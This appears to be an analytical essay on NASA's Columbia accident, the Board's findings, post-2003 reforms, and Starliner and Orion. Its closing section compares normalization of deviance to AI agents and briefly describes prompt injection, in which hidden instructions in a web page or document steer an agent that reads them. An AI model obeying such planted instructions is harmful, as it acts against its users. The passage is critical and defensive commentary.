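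On 24 January the team told Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support, that it had found no threat to safety but that its analysis was very uncertain. An hour later McCormack summarized this for Ham's Mission Management Team without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but Ham focused on whether the damage would only require repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed that it would. Nobody asked about the assumptions behind the analysis, and the official minutes left out the foam strike. Program rules required the Mission Management Team to meet every day, but it met five times in 16 days.

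Ham did doubt NASA's reasoning about foam. On 21 January she reread the case for flying after the foam loss on STS-112 and told Ron Dittemore, the program manager, that it "was lousy then and still is". But she was thinking mainly of the next mission, STS-114, which she was also helping to manage, and she did not apply the same doubt to the shuttle already in orbit. If the argument failed, NASA would have to fix the foam before STS-114 could launch, and the delay could affect Node 2.

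Safety representatives attended the engineers' and managers' meetings but challenged nothing. One who had worked on the analysis said he agreed with it. When a colleague at headquarters asked O'Connor about pictures, he deferred to the shuttle managers, although he had resigned in 1996 because he thought putting Johnson in charge was dangerous, and had questioned the foam rationale only three months earlier. His example suggests that safety staff with more formal authority might still have stayed silent unless they had been expected to use it.

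### The rescue that NASA worked out afterwards

The Board asked NASA what it could have done if it had known about the damage. NASA's study assumed that astronauts would inspect the wing during a spacewalk on the fifth day. By limiting their activity, the crew could have made the supplies that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin last until 15 February. Technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready to launch by 10 February without skipping necessary tests. Four astronauts would have flown it to Columbia and brought the seven crew members across on spacewalks.

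The Board called a rescue by Atlantis "challenging but feasible". Everything would have had to go right, and Atlantis would have launched with the same kind of foam ramp as Columbia. Managers would also have had to be certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, 22 January, the day Ham stopped the request for pictures. The alternative, which NASA considered high risk, was for the crew to fill the hole in Columbia's wing with scraps of metal and a bag of frozen water.

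So Ham may have been wrong that nothing could be done. Other managers shared her view, and they had reached it without studying the question. MPR News' *If space shuttle is doomed, do you tell the crew?* (2013) reports that, as Hale remembers it, his boss at NASA asked days before the accident whether the crew should be told if the shuttle was doomed. Managers still believed then that the heat shield was intact.

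### The night before Challenger's launch

In a teleconference of 34 people in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers asked NASA to delay the launch until the O-rings were at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, their temperature on a flight in January 1985. The engineers cited the soot that had leaked on that flight. But another seal had leaked at 75 degrees, and they could not show how the danger changed with temperature. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that they had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". The Rogers Commission agreed that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, and the Board found the same reversal in 2003.

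The reversal had different consequences in the two cases. Thiokol's engineers were asking NASA to postpone a launch, so agreeing with them would have immediately delayed the flight. The Debris Assessment Team was asking only for information and never recommended emergency action. Thiokol's managers overrode their engineers' advice, whereas Ham's team accepted an engineering conclusion without examining it.

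Everyone on the 1986 teleconference could also hear the disagreement. In 2003 the disagreement was spread across emails, telephone calls and separate meetings. Robert Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, simulated a landing with two flat tires in case the strike had damaged the wheel compartment. Ham's team had not requested this work and never learned of his concerns. Nobody had invited safety staff to the 1986 teleconference. They attended the meetings in 2003 but did not act as an independent check.

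### How far money and schedule caused the accident

The Board was careful in describing how cost and schedule had affected safety. On whether tight budgets had threatened safe operations, it wrote, "There is no straightforward answer." Senior managers denied that there had been undue pressure over Node 2, while many employees said there had been, and the Board thought the evidence favored the employees. But it formally found only that the countdown to Node 2's launch "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including the one about the foam loss on STS-112. The journalist Graham Warwick summed up the report more strongly, as describing an organization in which safety lost out to cost and schedule.

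That caution was justified. The schedule is a plausible reason for the treatment of STS-112, and Ham's emails show that it influenced what she paid attention to during Columbia's flight. It is a less convincing explanation for why she refused the pictures. She worried that turning the shuttle to photograph the wing would interrupt the crew's experiments, but that concerned this mission's timetable, not Node 2. Managers who thought that foam was harmless and that damage could not be repaired had little reason to want pictures, even without a deadline. The Node 2 date also had not stopped NASA from grounding the fleet over the cracked fuel lines, which it did consider dangerous.

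The budget cuts had more visible effects, such as the neglected cameras. These limited what NASA knew about the strike but did not determine how it responded. Managers declined military pictures that might have made up for the poor launch images.

Some people close to the investigation blamed managers more directly. A member of a Sandia National Laboratories team that had helped NASA find the cause wrote in a letter to Aerospace America that management was the root of the failure. A contributor to The Space Review who worked with the Board recalls that Gehman had ruled out a report focused on individuals because he did not want to supply names for what he called "the ritual beheadings that are a part of every democracy." The Board's emphasis on budgets and organization was therefore partly a choice about what kind of report to write.

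The same contributor counts Hale among the lower-level staff whose concerns senior management should not have been able to suppress, but Hale has judged himself more harshly. In January 2004, as deputy manager of the shuttle program, he publicly listed his own mistakes, which Oberg (2004) described as a break with NASA's past practice. In WGBH's *Total Failure When the Space Shuttle Didn't Come Home* (2017), he said he had known about the foam for years and had sat in meetings where he could have spoken up. "I was senior enough," he said, and called it probably the worst failure of his life.

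Hale's account is good evidence that a manager in his position had some freedom to object, but weaker evidence about the effect of money and deadlines, since people may not notice how these pressures shape their judgment. Senior managers' denials are of limited value for the same reason. One shuttle worker told the Board's investigators that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does."

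## What happened to the finding after 2003

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to change who made technical decisions, because telling people to be more careful will not help much if cost and schedule can affect their judgment without their noticing.

### What the Board asked for

The Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. Most concerned hardware, cameras and inspections. The main organizational remedy was an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. Only this body could grant waivers from technical requirements, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. Ron Dittemore's managers could not then have classed the STS-112 foam loss as an "action" instead of an anomaly, as they did in October 2002.

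The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own money and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff; the Rogers Commission had called for much the same in 1986. The Board's third organizational remedy was to have the office that coordinated the shuttle's parts cover the orbiter as well, so that someone would consider how foam from the tank could damage the wing.

Before the next launch, NASA only had to produce a detailed plan for these three changes, not complete them. It then had to report to Congress every year. The Board warned in Chapter 9 that the memory of Columbia would keep people careful for a while, but "that energy will inevitably dissipate over time", as it had at NASA before. The Board left enforcement to the White House and Congress, although it had held both partly responsible for the accident in Chapter 8. When staff and members of the House science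 committee later questioned Vaughan, one asked whether criminal charges were appropriate. Another grew angry when she explained how Congress's budget decisions had contributed to the accident.

### The verdict before the next launch

The morning after the Board published its report, Sean O'Keefe promised that NASA would "fully comply". At a retreat for NASA's leaders that October, Vaughan heard a senior administrator say that headquarters was looking into what it would mean to "legally comply" instead. Some managers at the retreat no longer knew which to tell their staff.

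O'Keefe had appointed an outside group, led by two veteran astronauts, to check NASA's work. This group, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), concluded on 28 June 2005 that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations.

| Subject | Recommendations met | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Foam and the heat shield | 1 of 4 | The tank still shed dangerous debris, and NASA had neither hardened the orbiter enough nor developed a reliable repair |
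| Pictures of the shuttle in flight | 4 of 4 | The cameras could still miss some damage |
| Preparation and records | 4 of 4 | None that affected the verdict |
| Management | 3 of 3 | NASA had a plan for reorganization, but its progress was uneven |

All three failures concerned the physical cause of the accident. NASA had removed the foam ramp that destroyed Columbia, but the limits it had given the tank's engineers for other debris did not match what the orbiter could withstand. After President Bush decided to retire the shuttle by 2010, NASA had also dropped its long-term plan to harden the orbiter.

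NASA met the Board's organizational requirement largely because it called only for a plan. NASA had placed a technical authority under its chief engineer, but some people inside the agency still opposed the idea. The agency openly refused to make the safety offices at its centers report to headquarters, and the Task Group sympathized. The group did not treat culture as a condition for flying, because the Board had made no specific recommendation on how to change it.

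### Seven members' objections

Seven members of the group added a much harsher assessment to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They agreed that the improvements were real but thought NASA had kept many of the habits the Board had criticized while making them.

Nine days after the accident, NASA's official date for the next launch was still 1 March 2003. The agency set 14 new dates before STS-114 flew on 26 July 2005. Since the launch usually seemed only months away, engineers chose what they could finish quickly. They picked a tile repair material because it would be available soon, and chose sensors for inspecting the orbiter before they knew how small a flaw the sensors had to detect. The full Task Group had nevertheless passed NASA on schedule pressure, reasoning that new planning tools should prevent it, though the previous two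 years gave little support to that prediction.

The seven members also saw managers getting around the rules. In February 2005 a senior manager told a certification review that items "don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody objected. The tank project recorded its unmet requirements in a "Verification Limitations Document" to avoid needing waivers. NASA accepted the risk of ice striking doors on the orbiter, and its official reason was "flight history", meaning that ice had never done critical damage there.

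Some of their criticism also applied to the Board's approach. They thought NASA should have weighed the Board's recommendations against the shuttle's other risks before accepting them all. They also complained that nobody had established who was responsible for losing Columbia, and argued that without consequences for failure, requirements turn into "best effort". This can be compatible with Vaughan's emphasis on the system if NASA penalizes people for skipping a required test, whatever the outcome, instead of looking for someone to blame after an accident.

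### STS-114 and the last shuttle flights

During the launch of STS-114, a piece of foam weighing about a pound broke off another ramp on the tank and missed the orbiter. NASA had reviewed that ramp beforehand and decided to leave it in place. Engineers had expected the largest debris to be about the size of a marshmallow and weigh a tenth of a pound, according to Space.com's *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. Before the flight, some officials were already calling the new tank "fixed" or the "safest ever", as the seven members had noted.

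NASA responded very differently than it had to STS-112. It grounded the fleet for almost a year and removed the ramp. At the review for the next flight, in June 2006, Bryan O'Connor, still head of safety, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, formally opposed launching because other foam on the tank remained dangerous. The new administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because he was concerned that a delay would force NASA to hurry later flights before the shuttle retired. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the orbiter was damaged. Schedule still mattered, but this time the objections reached the person making the decision, and he had to answer them.

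The shuttle's 22 flights between Columbia's loss and its retirement in July 2011, all without a fatal accident, are weak evidence that NASA's culture changed. Up to and including Columbia's last mission, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (111/113)²², or about 68 percent. Even a risk of 12.7 percent per flight would have produced such a run one time in 20. After Columbia, crews also inspected the heat shield in orbit and flew with a modified tank, so any improvement in safety could have come from these measures rather than from a change in culture. O'Connor's open dissent is better evidence of cultural change than the safe flights, though it is only one case.

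### Whether the Board chose the wrong model

The main scholarly objection concerns the standard by which the Board judged NASA. The Board drew on research into "high-reliability organizations", which run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Among its examples were the US Navy's submarine and nuclear reactor programs. Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, argued that the Board had misread and misapplied this research. In their view, NASA's human spaceflight programs had never been high-reliability organizations and could not become them. They proposed judging NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organization instead.

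The Board's description of the shuttle helps their case. A reactor crew repeats operations that engineers understand well, but the Board insisted that the shuttle was still experimental after more than 100 flights. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) went further in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, arguing that the conclusions of this research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems in general.

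In the Board's defense, it had acknowledged that the theory was not "entirely appropriate" for explaining the accident, and it used selected traits from the research as a yardstick. NASA's own history also supports the Board's central remedy. Before both accidents, the managers who judged whether a problem was dangerous were also responsible for keeping to the schedule, which is a reason to separate the two jobs whether or not a spacecraft resembles a submarine. The objection is stronger against the Board's hope that NASA could acquire the culture of the organizations the theory describes, because sociologists whose work Silbey reviewed doubt that anyone can use culture to prevent accidents.

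### What NASA took from Vaughan

In a chapter published by NASA (2006), Vaughan judged that the agency had taken up the part of her analysis about everyday decisions. A new engineering and safety center was to review problems that engineers had judged harmless and look for warnings they had missed. NASA had begun designing the center before the Board's report came out, and then discovered that it was not the independent authority the Board wanted.

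Vaughan was less impressed by NASA's attempt to change its culture. On 16 December 2003 the agency invited bids for a three-year project, at first giving bidders three weeks over the holidays, and it required data on cultural change within six months. Vaughan saw this as the same deadline pressure that the project was supposed to address. The contractor, BST, delivered its *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* in March 2004. She noted that only 40 percent of staff had initially answered BST's survey, and she doubted that insiders could see their own culture clearly. The plan would train managers to listen and engineers to speak up, but it did not address goals, schedules or the distribution of power. Meanwhile, the White House had given NASA the new goal of reaching Mars without enough money to pursue it.

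Vaughan had suggested placing sociologists and anthropologists inside NASA and replacing them every year before they grew used to its ways. The space station's program manager liked the idea but dropped it in February 2004, because he feared trouble if their results contradicted the contractor's. She therefore wrote her criticism after her own proposal had failed and while the changes were still under way. Still, her point about power is consistent with what the seven Task Group members reported, which was that more people at NASA were talking after the accident, but "not many more were listening."

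People at NASA took Vaughan's work personally. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports her memory of a woman at a NASA lunch who wept and said, "I can't believe we did this again." In January 2021, the director of the Johnson Space Center joined a panel on Vaughan's Challenger book, according to her curriculum vitae. The panel shows that NASA's leaders knew her argument, but not that they acted on it.

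### Starliner and Orion

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed test. Several thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time it could not fully control its movement. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty, and in March 2025 it returned the astronauts on a SpaceX craft.

On 19 February 2026, NASA released a 311-page report on the failed Starliner astronaut mission. The agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the "most troubling failure" was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware, Scientific American reported. NASA admitted that its wish to have two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering decisions. According to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026), the investigators described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant",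 and Isaacman said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". He also said that NASA's hands-off management of the contract had left the agency knowing too little about the capsule to certify it confidently. The Board had made a similar complaint about the shuttle contract of 1996.

Michael Roberto, a business scholar whose research on Columbia examined why technical experts found it hard to dissent or share bad news, wrote in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026) that many of the same challenges had led to Starliner's problems. NASA classed the flight as a "Type A mishap", the category that also covers both shuttle accidents, but SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman said the label was not meant to equate the flight with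 those accidents. That distinction is reasonable, because in 2003 managers declined even to look at the damage, whereas in 2024 NASA tested the thrusters for weeks and then decided not to risk the crew.

The dispute over the Orion capsule concerned its heat shield, which lost charred material in more than 100 places on an uncrewed flight around the moon in 2022. NASA concluded that trapped gas had cracked the shield. It kept the design for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, but changed the re-entry path. Charles Camarda, a heat shield researcher who had flown on STS-114, objected that NASA did not understand the problem well enough and was reasoning as it had before Challenger and Columbia. Isaacman reviewed the evidence in January 2026 and expressed full confidence in the shield. NASA had investigated the damage at length and changed its plans, which it had not done for foam in 2002.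 But as with foam, one safe re-entry cannot settle whether NASA understood the risk well enough.

### The comparison with artificial intelligence

Some writers on AI security have borrowed Vaughan's term. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies increasingly trust the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, even though they know it is unreliable. He says they let AI agents, which use these models to carry out tasks, take consequential actions with less human checking because nothing has gone badly wrong so far. He worries especially about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. His evidence includes vendors' warnings about this danger in products they were already offering.

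The programmer Simon Willison applied the argument to coding agents, predicting in January 2026 that they were due for a "Challenger disaster". He admitted that he ran them with few safeguards himself and felt more comfortable each time nothing went wrong.

The reasoning from past luck is the same as NASA's, but other parts of the comparison are weaker. Anyone could measure NASA's departures against a written design rule, but AI agents have no agreed specification. The nearest equivalent is the old security principle that software should not act on untrusted input without checking it. The engineers Vaughan studied also believed they had shown the risk to be small, whereas a company that warns its customers about an unsolved danger knows it has not shown this. That may be an ordinary commercial gamble, closer to Feynman's Russian roulette than to Vaughan's theory. Neither writer has anything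 like NASA's flight-by-flight record of damage, so it is hard to tell whether standards are slipping or never existed. The danger may also be greater than the comparison suggests, because attackers look for weaknesses, whereas foam fell at random. A system that has been safe so far may not have attracted their attention yet.
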